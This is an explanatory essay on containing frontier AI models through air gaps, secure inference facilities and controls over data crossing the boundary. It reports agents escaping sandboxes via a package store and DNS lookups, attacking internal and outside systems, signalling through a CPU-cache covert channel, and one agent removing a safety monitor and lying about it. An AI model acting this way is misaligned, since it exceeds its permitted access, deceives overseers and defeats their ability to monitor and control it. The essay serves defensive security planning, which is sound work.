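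David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before leaving the company, argued in The Atlantic that AI developers should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. Those industries build in enough redundancy that no single machine failure or human error should cause a disaster (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). When an automatic stop failed on 20 September, the backup was a person who had to notice the failure and intervene. A safer design would cut the network connection as soon as a serious alert appeared and let staff restore it once they had shown that the alert was false. False alarms would then interrupt expensive training runs, which is presumably why a developer might prefer that a person decide. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

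OpenAI abandoned the training run and limited DNS lookups to a short list of approved names and record types. It also put blocks in two separate security systems, either of which alone should have stopped this agent. These repairs are sensible, but they address a route that OpenAI already knows about.

In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reported that the research firm Transluce AI had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend, 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about it.

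### Whether any of these environments was air-gapped

None of the environments that the companies described was physically air-gapped. In his conference keynote, Vaughan said that the environment in the July escape was isolated by a software setting that turned off the internet on a shared cloud computer, not by an unplugged cable, Computertrends reported. Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also said that OpenAI's sandbox was not completely cut off from network or internet access, according to Gold's CNN report *What went wrong*.

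The same conclusion holds for the other cases, because each depended on an outside connection. A contractor cannot accidentally leave an air-gapped environment online through a wrong setting, because the environment has no connection for the setting to control. An agent cannot query an outside chatbot through DNS unless its lookups can leave the building. Kimi K3 could not have copied answers from GitHub without a connection to GitHub.

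The 2026 escapes are therefore strong evidence against relying on logical isolation for very capable agents. They provide little evidence about how well a physical air gap would perform, since nobody in these cases had one. An air gap would have blocked the route the agents used to attack outside companies. But between 13 and 19 July the agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full administrator control of a group of computers there. They could have done this without going online if the package store and those computers had been inside the same air gap.

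### OpenAI's offline training

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access. Agents in training still use browsers, coding tools and other software, but instead of live websites they get a stored and indexed copy of web material, which OpenAI calls an "offline world". They can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised them to contact. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, so some tests may still go online.

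OpenAI also changed its standard for the boundary. It now defines which resources an agent may use and designs the surrounding systems to enforce that limit even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. In July, the package store had worked for agents that only tried to get packages. Under the new standard, its designers would have had to assume that agents would attack it.

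OpenAI tested the boundary by having teams of agents attack it. The agents used its most capable hacking models, including the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. They processed hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to break out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. OpenAI contributed fixes to several widely used open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's cloud computing.

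The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that agents on separate virtual machines also passed each other test secrets without a network link or shared file, by timing a part of the processor that both machines used. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. It could let agents cooperate when their developer wants them to work alone, but it would not put them online, because it reaches only as far as the shared hardware. To close it completely, OpenAI would have to run agents on separate physical machines, which would be much more expensive. It has instead added checks for this behaviour to its monitoring.

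After the July escape, OpenAI removed many of its training environment's outside links but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, so staff could still follow and record a run and check who was logging in. The most important finding, which Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes from OpenAI, was that the agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI then installed software fixes, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

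OpenAI's short public statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), sounds more reassuring. It claims that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. That can be true even if the agents did find routes, as long as those routes were difficult to use or would have triggered an alert. The barrier's strength therefore depends partly on the monitors and on a person or system acting on the alert, which took more than two hours on 20 September.

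The monitors also have weaknesses. According to The Vanguard USA, news came out on 21 October, two days before the announcement, that a GPT-6 Astra agent doing internal coding work had removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, but accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, this time with a newer monitoring system. The newer system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model had logged in to other running machines without a good reason, which might look more serious in a facility meant to keep agents apart.

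OpenAI has not air-gapped its training, though some coverage could give that impression. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. OpenAI's training environment is logically isolated, with fewer connections than before and better defences around them.

| | OpenAI's sandbox in July | OpenAI's training since October | Physical air gap |
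|---|---|---|---|
| Physical route to the internet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web material for agents | None when internet access was off | Stored copy | Stored copy, carried in by hand |
| Metrics, logging and authentication | Outside links | Fewer outside links, more tightly restricted | Only inside the facility |
| Contact between agents | Blocked in most runs, but possible through the package store | Authorised agents only | Depends on the design inside |
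| How an agent could get online | A flaw in a permitted service | A flaw or wrong setting in a remaining link | Someone connects a cable or device |

OpenAI has done much of the work an air gap would require, because its agents can now train without the live web. Its remaining outside connections mainly serve the people and systems that run the training. Some of those services could move inside the facility, with a local server checking logins and on-site staff reading the logs. A developer that considers this too expensive can at least list every remaining connection and have capable models attack each one, as OpenAI did.

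OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that the company did not describe the improvements needed. The scientists' open letter has the same weakness. OpenAI's policy also covers only training and most testing, so a finished model can still work online for customers.

### What offline research costs

An offline copy of the web is less realistic than the web itself. OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching models to browse. A stored page cannot accept a payment, show today's prices or send a confirmation email unless the developer builds a simulation of these functions. A model trained only on copies may do worse on real websites, and offline tests may fail to predict what it will do there. This loss of realism probably matters most for assistants whose main job is to use the web, and less for hacking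 tests, because their targets can usually be copied.

Poor realism can also give an agent a reason to look for a way out. On 20 September the agent tried DNS after its search tools had failed to find what it needed. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed with each other in July were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. A developer that takes away the internet therefore needs to ensure that agents can either complete their tasks with what is left or report impossible tasks without penalty. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. A well-stocked offline environment should also give agents less reason to look for a way out.

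OpenAI also lost time. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The September failure stopped frontier training again for about eleven days, until 1 October. Other work waited while engineers moved it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI described the cost and the delays as great but gave no monetary figure.

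Much of this came from rebuilding isolation in a hurry after the old version had failed. A developer that planned for offline training from the start would avoid some of the pauses, though it would first have to build the stored web and the secure systems. A fair comparison would also include the consequences of the escapes, including weeks of investigation and the harm to Hugging Face and others.

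Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to research. OpenAI estimates that its system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so models running on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more. The first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which use more computing power. Attack testing also uses computing power, and OpenAI has reserved some to continue it indefinitely.

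A developer with a physical air gap might spend less on watching for attempts to get online, but it would still need to check whether agents were cheating, attacking systems inside the facility or working together without permission. Disconnection would therefore not save the whole 20%.

The largest extra cost of a physical air gap may be getting engineers to the site, since they are used to working through the cloud. Ji told CNN that companies should isolate their test models more aggressively, and that this "might require flying engineers out to a data center" to plug into the network there. She would also give staff a way to cut a model's network access by hand during risky tests, such as a test of whether an agent can hack a bank. Gold compared such tests with research on dangerous viruses, which biologists must do in a laboratory under strict rules to prevent leaks.

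Working on site would slow researchers down. They are used to starting an experiment from a laptop, checking it from home and fixing it within minutes. In an air-gapped facility, they would have to travel or rely on local staff who might not understand the experiment. A developer would need enough people to cover nights and weekends, and somebody would have to carry in every software update. Outside testers would also have to come to the facility, although this would remove the risk that a contractor's network was connected to the internet.

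Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, told Fortune in October that air-gapping AI data centres would carry heavy overhead, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Adler, who is not generally opposed to strict safeguards, now runs the safety group Guidelight AI Standards and told CNN in July that the Hugging Face attack should be treated as a warning shot. His concern should be taken seriously, particularly for training, which can occupy a whole data centre for months and needs constant attention from many engineers.

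Ji's proposal is easier to carry out because it concerns tests. A test of dangerous abilities can finish in days or weeks, and a small team can prepare the targets and software in advance. The test may still need a lot of hardware, since OpenAI's July test involved tens of thousands of agents, but a developer could run the agents in smaller batches and wait longer for the result. The developer could start by air-gapping the hacking tests and keep using logical isolation for training while it works out how to move the remaining services inside the air gap.

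Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CNN that companies have a strong incentive to avoid security controls unless their competitors have them too. The early signs are better than his argument would predict. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and neither company waited for a law. Both companies acted after embarrassing failures, though, and a developer that has not yet had one may be less willing to accept the drawbacks.

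## Running a finished model in a disconnected facility

A finished model is easier to disconnect than one in training. Its weights no longer change, it doesn't need a stored copy of the web to learn from, and its operator can keep one version running for months. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, describes versions that stay the same across millions of requests. The paper also helps explain why companies rarely disconnect finished models. Developers tend to train on purpose-built clusters that they control tightly, but they need rented chips and shared data centres in many places to serve the public. A developer that moved a model into one sealed building would lose that extra capacity and every customer who could reach the model only over the internet.

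### OpenAI's 2024 objection

In May 2024, two years before its agents got out through the package store, OpenAI explained in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* why it did not want to rely on air gaps to protect its model weights. It called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises of isolating a connected service, and argued that nearly all the benefit of model weights to society comes from using them online. Customers have to send requests to the machines that hold the weights, and researchers need access to those machines to train new models.

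OpenAI compared model weights with secrets that people keep offline. A root certificate authority can permanently isolate its master key, the ultimate basis for verifying websites' identities, from the internet, and a cryptocurrency owner can do the same with a "cold wallet". These keys can stay in a safe because their owners seldom need them. But model weights have to be decrypted and loaded into working machines to answer any question, so a busy service has them exposed in memory all day.

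OpenAI still wanted "flexible network isolation" that would let AI systems work while cut off from the internet and other untrusted networks. It thought this might suit the most sensitive work, but not internet-facing tools.

It also warned that the management network, which engineers use to start, repair and reconfigure machines, needs similar protection. Disconnecting only the main network does not create an air gap. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the US policy institute IAPS, lists management networks among the routes a thief could use to steal model weights.

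In its 2024 work on weight security, RAND similarly assumed that common uses of frontier models require high availability online, which limits how far anyone can isolate them, "at least in the commercial context". That limit may not apply to users who are not ordinary commercial customers, and RAND later designed a facility for them.

### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report groups attackers by the resources they could put into one operation and defines a security level to match each group. It draws partly on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply.

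| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
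| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Attackers at SL5 have a thousand times the budget of those at SL3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also assumes they have state infrastructure, access to systems built up over decades, and expertise years ahead of anything public. Such an attacker could place an employee inside the company or tamper with chips before delivery.

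An ordinary company could reach SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue that NIST publishes, against 31 kinds of attack. RAND thinks a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. According to Irregular, a testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, SL4 and SL5 are for models whose theft would be dangerous as well as expensive.

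The task force behind the SL5 standard hopes to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its draft focuses on what a company must order years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The task force mainly has in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. States would have a strong motive to steal such a company's model, and much of the model's value would come from work inside the company rather than from customers. This weakens OpenAI's 2024 argument, because a model that mostly does research for its developer has less need to be on the internet.

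### RAND's inference facility

In August 2026, RAND published its design for "secure inference data centers", SL5 facilities that only run trained models. They are meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data against the most advanced states. Leaving out training removes most of the researchers, most of the experimental code and the large flow of outside data.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for messages between them, so that an attacker who takes over one part should not automatically get the rest. The part that receives questions from outside is the most likely to be compromised because it has to handle whatever people send it, but it doesn't need to hold the weights.

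A facility built on these principles could handle a question as follows. A user types it on an outside terminal, which puts it into a fixed format and sends it through an inward data diode. A small computer on the other side checks the format and passes the text to the machines that hold the weights. The model produces an answer, a second small computer checks its format and length, and an outward diode carries it to the user. The machines with the weights never exchange messages directly with the outside terminal.

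Ordinary network software doesn't work over a diode, because the receiver normally confirms each packet of data and the sender repeats any that went missing. The diode blocks those confirmations, so the sender has to transmit spare copies from the start. If the link loses one packet in 10,000 at random, sending everything twice cuts the loss to about one in 100 million. The user's terminal also has to number its questions so that it can match each answer to its question. If the facility breaks down, the user stops receiving answers and gets no error message.

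Two diodes pointing in opposite directions form a two-way connection, so a facility like this is not strictly air-gapped. The advantage over an ordinary cable is that the designers can make each direction simple and check it separately. An outside attacker can submit a question but cannot log in, browse the files or exchange data back and forth with the machines behind the first checkpoint. The outward link is more worrying than the inward one because the attacker can still read whatever the answers contain.

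Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. For example, a proof can establish that the checking program rejects every header outside the permitted format. Testing cannot establish this, because even a 64-byte header has 2⁵¹² possible values and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

A formal proof covers only what its specification describes. Engineers can prove that an answer has the right length and went through the right checkpoint, but nobody can currently prove that a large language model's answer contains no dangerous advice. A proof about a protocol also assumes that the hardware behaves as described and that the technician connected the diode the right way round. RAND reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance and keeps features to a minimum, which makes sense because proofs get much harder as programs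 grow.

The software in RAND's facility is fixed, meaning the operator does not install new programs as needs arise. The SL5 standard shows how to enforce such a rule. Machines inside its weight enclaves run only programs on an approved list, and the organisation must test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters. A signature is a number computed from the program and a secret key. Changing one character of the program makes the signature invalid, so the machine would not run the altered version.

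Signing doesn't stop an attacker who can misuse approved programs. The standard warns of "composition attacks", which combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. For example, one program might be allowed to copy weights between two areas of memory, and another to send the contents of the second area to a user. The standard suggests either restricting the machines to a few large programs and verifying that no combination of them leaks, or having the chip itself check that operations run in an approved order.

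### What the facility gives up

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of conference slides from March, describes how engineers arrive at a facility like this. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young set out to protect an AI data centre from a hostile state. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent rather than a list of attacks, then cut every step and feature the data centre could do without. Their design has fixed software, custom equipment, restricted physical deliveries, very few people on site and no networking. They accepted that the service would be intermittent and that users would have to wait.

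Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside", and they treated theirs as a factory that takes in a few materials and makes one product. Their conclusion is probably right for SL5, because a general-purpose data centre has to support remote administration, many kinds of software and frequent repairs, and each of these gives a well-funded attacker a possible way in.

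RAND admits that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its facility unsuitable for general use. A coding assistant that has to install new packages would be of little use there, as would a customer service agent that needs live access to orders and payments. A model that summarises documents, plans logistics from a fixed dataset or answers technical questions would lose much less of its usefulness.

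The uses RAND recommends are national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. National security is the obvious fit because its users already work in closed buildings and tolerate slow procedures. Emergency response is less suited to a service that makes users wait, as Comer and Young's would. A disaster agency might still value a model that keeps running when the internet is down, but it would need its own reliable link to the facility and a copy of the model that could answer within seconds.

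RAND says operators could build these facilities today with proven technologies, which sounds more optimistic than the other estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), citing a 2024 RAND report, warned that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a sealed module containing an AI chip that can only run inference, with no general commands an intruder could use to copy the weights. It reports that leading firms expect to need 18 months to four years to make such equipment resist tampering by a state.

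Part of the difference is in what each design is meant to protect. The sealed module has to survive an attacker who is holding it, whereas RAND's facility can rely on walls, guards and checkpoints to keep attackers away from the chips. The SL5 task force wants to secure training and research too, which is a much bigger job than running one fixed model.

Still, an SL5 attacker may have an insider on the staff, in which case the chips' resistance to tampering matters. According to *AI Security Priorities*, FIPS 140-3, the American standard for tamper-resistant security equipment, was not explicitly designed for state attackers. The SL5 standard also identifies gaps in current AI chips. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and chip makers' own threat models leave out physical attacks. RAND's claim is therefore more convincing for the diodes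 and the building than for the chips. RAND itself recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes.

Ordinary data centres are a poor starting point for a disconnected facility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not written for AI training. The SL5 standard draws on the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. It requires double-doored entrances that stop one person following another in, and shielding against stray radio signals. Encrypted links between sites must pass through two devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

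### Models on isolated government networks

Governments had started running large models offline before RAND published its design. In May 2024, Microsoft disclosed that it had deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. That year, Google began offering its Gemini models on an air-gapped version of its cloud, which customers can run in their own buildings.

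Smaller suppliers compete for the same customers. SambaNova's *Fast, secure AI inference for mission-critical government workloads* advertises fully disconnected systems that keep questions, answers and models inside the agency. This is a vendor's sales page, but the claim is technically unsurprising.

These deployments show that OpenAI's second argument was too broad. Users have to be able to reach a running model, but they don't have to reach it over the internet. An intelligence analyst already works on an isolated network all day, and a model on that network is as convenient for her as ChatGPT is for everybody else. OpenAI's argument does hold for a business with millions of customers around the world, which is the business OpenAI was mostly in.

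A "disconnected" government cloud can be a few machines in a locked room or a national network. On a national network, a misbehaving agent has thousands of other computers to attack. Buyers should state which kind they want and whether the management network is also inside the boundary.

Getting the weights into an isolated facility is fairly easy. RAND's 2024 report cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. An inward link running at a gigabit per second would deliver one terabyte in a little over two hours, and a courier could carry the same amount on one drive. The recipient can then check whether anyone altered the file on the way by computing a short fingerprint of it and comparing that with one the developer sent separately.

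Checking a new model takes longer than delivering it, because staff have to approve the software that comes with it and test whether the model still does their work properly. They may reasonably decide to skip some versions, and their model then falls behind those on the open market. The checks also delay safety fixes. If somebody discovers a phrase that bypasses a model's safeguards, the developer can block it on its own service the same day, but the copy in the sealed facility stays vulnerable until the next approved delivery.

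One compensating advantage of a static model is that its operator can test a single version thoroughly and know that nobody will replace it unexpectedly. The developer of a cloud service may change the model or its instructions without telling the customer, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

### What the developer can no longer see

A developer that runs a model in its own data centre can look for misuse, ban a customer, update its classifiers or withdraw the model. It can do none of this remotely once the model is behind someone else's air gap. Losing these controls matters most for failures like OpenAI's in July 2026, when the company might have caught the agents if it had switched on its own monitors. In a customer's facility, someone other than the developer has to run the monitors, read the alerts and recognise the worrying ones.

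The developer also learns less about its own model. Much of what companies know about strange behaviour comes from seeing huge numbers of real conversations. A fault that occurs once in a million requests might appear every day on a public service but once a decade in a small agency. If it occurs only in classified work, the agency may never be able to describe it to the engineers who could fix it.

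There are decent reasons to accept this. An intelligence agency cannot let a company's staff read its questions, because they would often reveal what it is investigating. A government might also object to a private company having the power to switch off a system that the government depends on in a war. But if neither the developer nor anybody independent of the users can see how the model is used, nobody is in a position to notice abuse. An agency could have its inspector general or another cleared reviewer outside the team that uses the model check for abuse. The developer could also send cleared employees to work inside the facility, though they might not be free to tell their colleagues what they found.

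Some companies want to replace trust in the customer with a technical lock. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes one called the Weight Custody Manifest, from the security company OPAQUE. The developer delivers the weights encrypted and sets conditions for unlocking them. To run the model, a machine requests a single-use challenge from a "key broker". The machine's chips return a signed statement that identifies the hardware and the exact software running on it. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, recent and not revoked, then sends a decryption key that only that machine can open, and only in that session. If anything fails to match, the weights stay locked. The developer can also withdraw access later.

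An air gap makes it awkward to control access to the model through a broker, because the machine has to reach the broker. A broker outside the facility would need a connection, while one inside would be in the customer's building, and the developer could withdraw access only if somebody carried the instruction in. The developer could issue keys that expire after, say, 30 days, so that a customer who refused to cooperate would eventually lose access to the model. This would require hardware with a clock that the customer couldn't set back. A government may not accept a defence system that stops working when a company declines to renew the keys.

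The lock is also unproven against a determined customer. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on a real Nvidia H100 chip and on servers from two cloud companies, but its public test kit uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing all 91 tests therefore shows that the program's logic works, but not that any particular machine is secure. If an attacker has extracted a signing key from a chip, the broker cannot distinguish forged evidence from real evidence. Researchers have already demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this type. The lock is weakest in a building the customer owns, where the developer has the least oversight and the customer can spend as long as it likes on such an attack.

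Locks like this are part of a wider technique called confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read. A paper by Anthropic and Irregular distinguishes two uses of it for inference, hiding the customer's questions from whoever runs the service and hiding the model from whoever runs the hardware. Irregular says RAND's 2024 report strongly recommended the technique, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5.

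The first use can make oversight worse. If nobody who runs the service can read the questions, nobody can check them for attempts to build a weapon, unless a monitoring program runs inside the protected area and is allowed to raise an alarm. The customer and the developer would have to agree in advance on what the alarm could reveal. If it revealed only the number of blocked requests, it would expose little about an agency's work, but the developer would still know that something was wrong.

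### Keeping secrets in and keeping a model in

Most of the government systems exist to keep secrets in. Viggh and Tsagaratos, whose work the US Air Force sponsored, give the example of Samsung's source code leaking through ChatGPT. They also worry that hidden biases in a cloud model could influence reports or executive decisions. An air gap addresses leaks by keeping text off outside networks, but a biased model remains biased inside the facility.

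A facility for containing a dangerous model has to guard against threats that may start inside it. The SL5 standard describes a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. It predicts that most of its defences against states will also help with such a model, but the current draft leaves measures specific to this threat to later versions.

| Control | Keeping secrets in | Keeping a dangerous model in |
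|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Stops remote theft | Stops attacks on outside systems |
| Two people present for sensitive work | One employee cannot copy the weights alone | One employee cannot connect the model alone |
| Signed software only | Keeps out a spy's programs | Stops an agent running programs it has written |
| Radio shielding | Blocks eavesdroppers nearby | Matters only if someone outside is listening for the model |
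| Weights encrypted in memory | Protects against theft | Does little, since an agent can do damage without copying itself |
| Barriers between the model and other machines inside | Useful | Essential |
| Full records of what the model does | Creates another secret to protect | Essential |

The first three controls serve both purposes, which helps anyone who already runs a classified facility, but two-person rules need some adjustment. A spy has to recruit or deceive an employee from outside, while a model may talk to the same employees every day and could try to persuade them. Having a second person present helps only if that person has not also been talking to the model regularly.

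Requiring all software to be approved and signed before it runs restricts a dangerous model more than it restricts a spy, because much of an agent's power comes from writing a program and running it immediately. A strict rule also removes much of the reason to use an agent. The SL5 standard therefore lets AI models run research experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network, away from the enclaves that hold the weights. An agent can then write and run code, but only on machines that don't hold its weights.

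The two purposes conflict over record-keeping. SambaNova promises not to store questions or answers, which appeals to an agency worried about leaks. An operator worried about the model needs records, because it can't investigate an incident without knowing what the model did. It could keep them inside the air gap, delete them after a fixed period and let only a few reviewers read them. The records would be a tempting target for a spy, but the spy would need to enter the building to reach them.

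The two kinds of facility should also respond differently to an emergency. A military command wants its model to keep running during an attack, and the SL5 standard lists availability among its objectives, alongside secrecy and protection from tampering. An operator containing a dangerous model wants it to stop at the first serious alarm, even if the alarm turns out to be false. In 2024 OpenAI suggested researching remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data. A remote switch would need its own connection into an air-gapped facility, so the switch has to be inside, with someone on duty who has the authority to use it.

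## Controlling what crosses the gap

The operator of an air-gapped facility still has to bring in software, data, questions, spare parts and people, and has to let answers out. Any of these crossings could let an attacker, a careless employee or the model itself get around the air gap. The table lists the usual control for each crossing and a sign that the control has stopped working.

| Crossing | Usual control | Sign that it is failing |
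|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Signed files, tests on a separate machine, approval by two people | Programs run inside that nobody can match to an approval |
| New data | Automatic scanning in a separate area, human review of anything suspicious | The scanner misses harmless test files that staff have planted |
| Questions | Fixed format and length, named users, a log | Users keep rewording a refused question until the model answers it |
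| Answers | Review before release, a cap on volume | Reviewers approve long answers within seconds |
| Maintenance staff | Vetting, a constant escort, a record of the work | The record doesn't match the machines that somebody opened |
| Replacement hardware | Inspection before use, destruction of old disks on site | Serial numbers don't match the inspection record, or a disk is missing |

Staff will miss most of these signs unless they look for them. A scanner that has flagged nothing for six months may have scanned only clean data, or it may be broken. Planting a test file is the simplest way to find out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes a similar check for outgoing data, a NIST control called an exfiltration test, in which staff try to get information past their own defences.

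### Files, people and parts coming in

The standard requires all outside data to be held in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic detectors scan it for material meant to manipulate a model, such as poisoned training examples or instructions hidden in a document. They quarantine anything suspicious, and a human reviewer decides whether to clear it. The rule covers text, images, audio, video and code, whatever their intended use.

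Reviewers only have to check the files that the detectors quarantine, or a sample of them, so a person may never see a file that the detectors wrongly pass. The SL5 standard acknowledges that even the best detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It asks operators to record which version of a detector checked each file, so that they can rescan old data when the detectors improve. Rescanning helps with documents that have not yet been used, but a model may already have learned from a poisoned training file by the time a better detector finds it.

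Software is easier to check because it comes signed, but a signature doesn't show that the program is harmless. If somebody tampered with the program before the supplier signed it, or stole the supplier's signing key, the signature will still be valid. Operators therefore test each update on a separate machine and have two people approve it. The second approval adds little if the second person approves the update because the first one did. NIST suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder, which might also stop two colleagues from getting used to trusting each other.

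This procedure is hardest to follow when an update is urgent. When a supplier announces a serious flaw, staff have a good reason to skip the tests, and an attacker who knows this could disguise a malicious file as an urgent repair. An operator can allow a shorter set of tests for emergencies, but it should count how many updates go through that route, because the full procedure offers little protection if most updates bypass it.

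A question can be an attack too, because a language model may treat text that a user pastes in as instructions. The SL5 standard includes prompts in the data that operators must screen. In a facility meant to contain dangerous knowledge, the user may also be a threat. A log of questions under real names lets a reviewer see patterns that no single question would reveal, such as one user asking about the same forbidden subject in six different ways.

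Maintenance technicians are a problem because they may have a legitimate reason to touch almost anything. The standard requires a constant escort for every visitor who lacks its highest level of internal clearance, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. An escort can stop a technician from entering the wrong room, but may not know whether a cable the technician plugs in belongs there. An engineer who knows the equipment should check the ports and cables against a written list after each visit.

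For new hardware, the standard calls for operators to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, and to inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Sampling is good at finding a batch that is faulty throughout but poor at finding a few altered chips. If an attacker has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and the test would still have to recognise the alteration.

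Old hardware can carry data out. A supplier may expect a faulty disk back under warranty, but the disk could hold a copy of the weights. The operator should destroy the disk inside the facility and pay for the replacement.

### How malware reached isolated networks

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the most famous case. It reached Iran's isolated site at Natanz, probably on a USB drive, and damaged the site's uranium centrifuges. Some of its files had valid signatures, made with keys stolen from two hardware companies, so checking signatures alone would have let them through.

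Two years earlier, a malicious program known as agent.btz got into classified US military networks after someone in the Middle East used a thumb drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", as CHDS, a homeland security school, reported. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, later traced the Pentagon's focus on cyberdefence to the incident.

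Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. But Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reported that some of the troops who had worked to contain the program found this claim hard to support. The program was a variant of a three-year-old worm and relatively harmless. If the troops were right, the case is more worrying for anyone who runs an air gap, because staff had carried a common worm onto classified computers in the course of ordinary work, without a spy directing it there.

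The military responded by banning all removable storage, but it eventually lifted the ban, according to Threatpost. A total ban is hard to maintain when people have to move files and have no other approved way to do it.

The broadest evidence comes from ESET, a security company that reviewed 17 sets of malware built to spy on air-gapped networks. Researchers had found them over 15 years, including four in the final year. All 17 used USB drives and attacked only Windows computers, SecurityWeek reported. In a later case, a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal information from the air-gapped systems of several European governments at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

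ESET counted only malware that set up an offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker, so its count does not show how often air gaps fail. It leaves out employees who copied files for themselves and attacks that remain undiscovered. The Windows result probably reflects the office computers that these spies wanted to reach. AI servers mostly run Linux, but the people who prepare files for them may well use Windows.

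Researchers have also demonstrated many ways to leak data from isolated computers through physical signals, but as of December 2021 no publicly disclosed attack had used one, according to ESET's blog, WeLiveSecurity (2021).

An operator with a limited budget should start with removable drives. A drive that staff carry in, use and carry out again is a slow two-way connection, and spying software needs both directions to receive orders and send back what it finds. The operator can block the return path by keeping every incoming drive inside until staff destroy it, and by copying outgoing files onto new media. A one-way link would also block the return path, without the need for drives.

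ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned that air gapping "is not a silver bullet" and does not protect outdated systems or make up for employees' poor habits. ESET noted that up-to-date security software can block several kinds of attack. This advice is awkward for an air-gapped site, because the updates have to come in by the same route that attackers use.

None of these cases involved an AI model. The hostile programs had to get in from outside, whereas a dangerous model held in a containment facility is a possible attacker that is inside from the start. The model may also write the files that staff later carry out. Outgoing media therefore needs at least as much checking as incoming media, but most procedures that operators could copy from older air-gapped networks focus on what comes in.

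### How long a leak takes

Operators can also limit how fast data leaves. The time that a transfer takes, in seconds, is

t = 8 × S / R

where S is the size in bytes, R is the speed in bits per second, and the 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A gigabit link could leak that file in the same two hours or so that it takes to deliver one. At a kilobit per second, the theft would take about 250 years.

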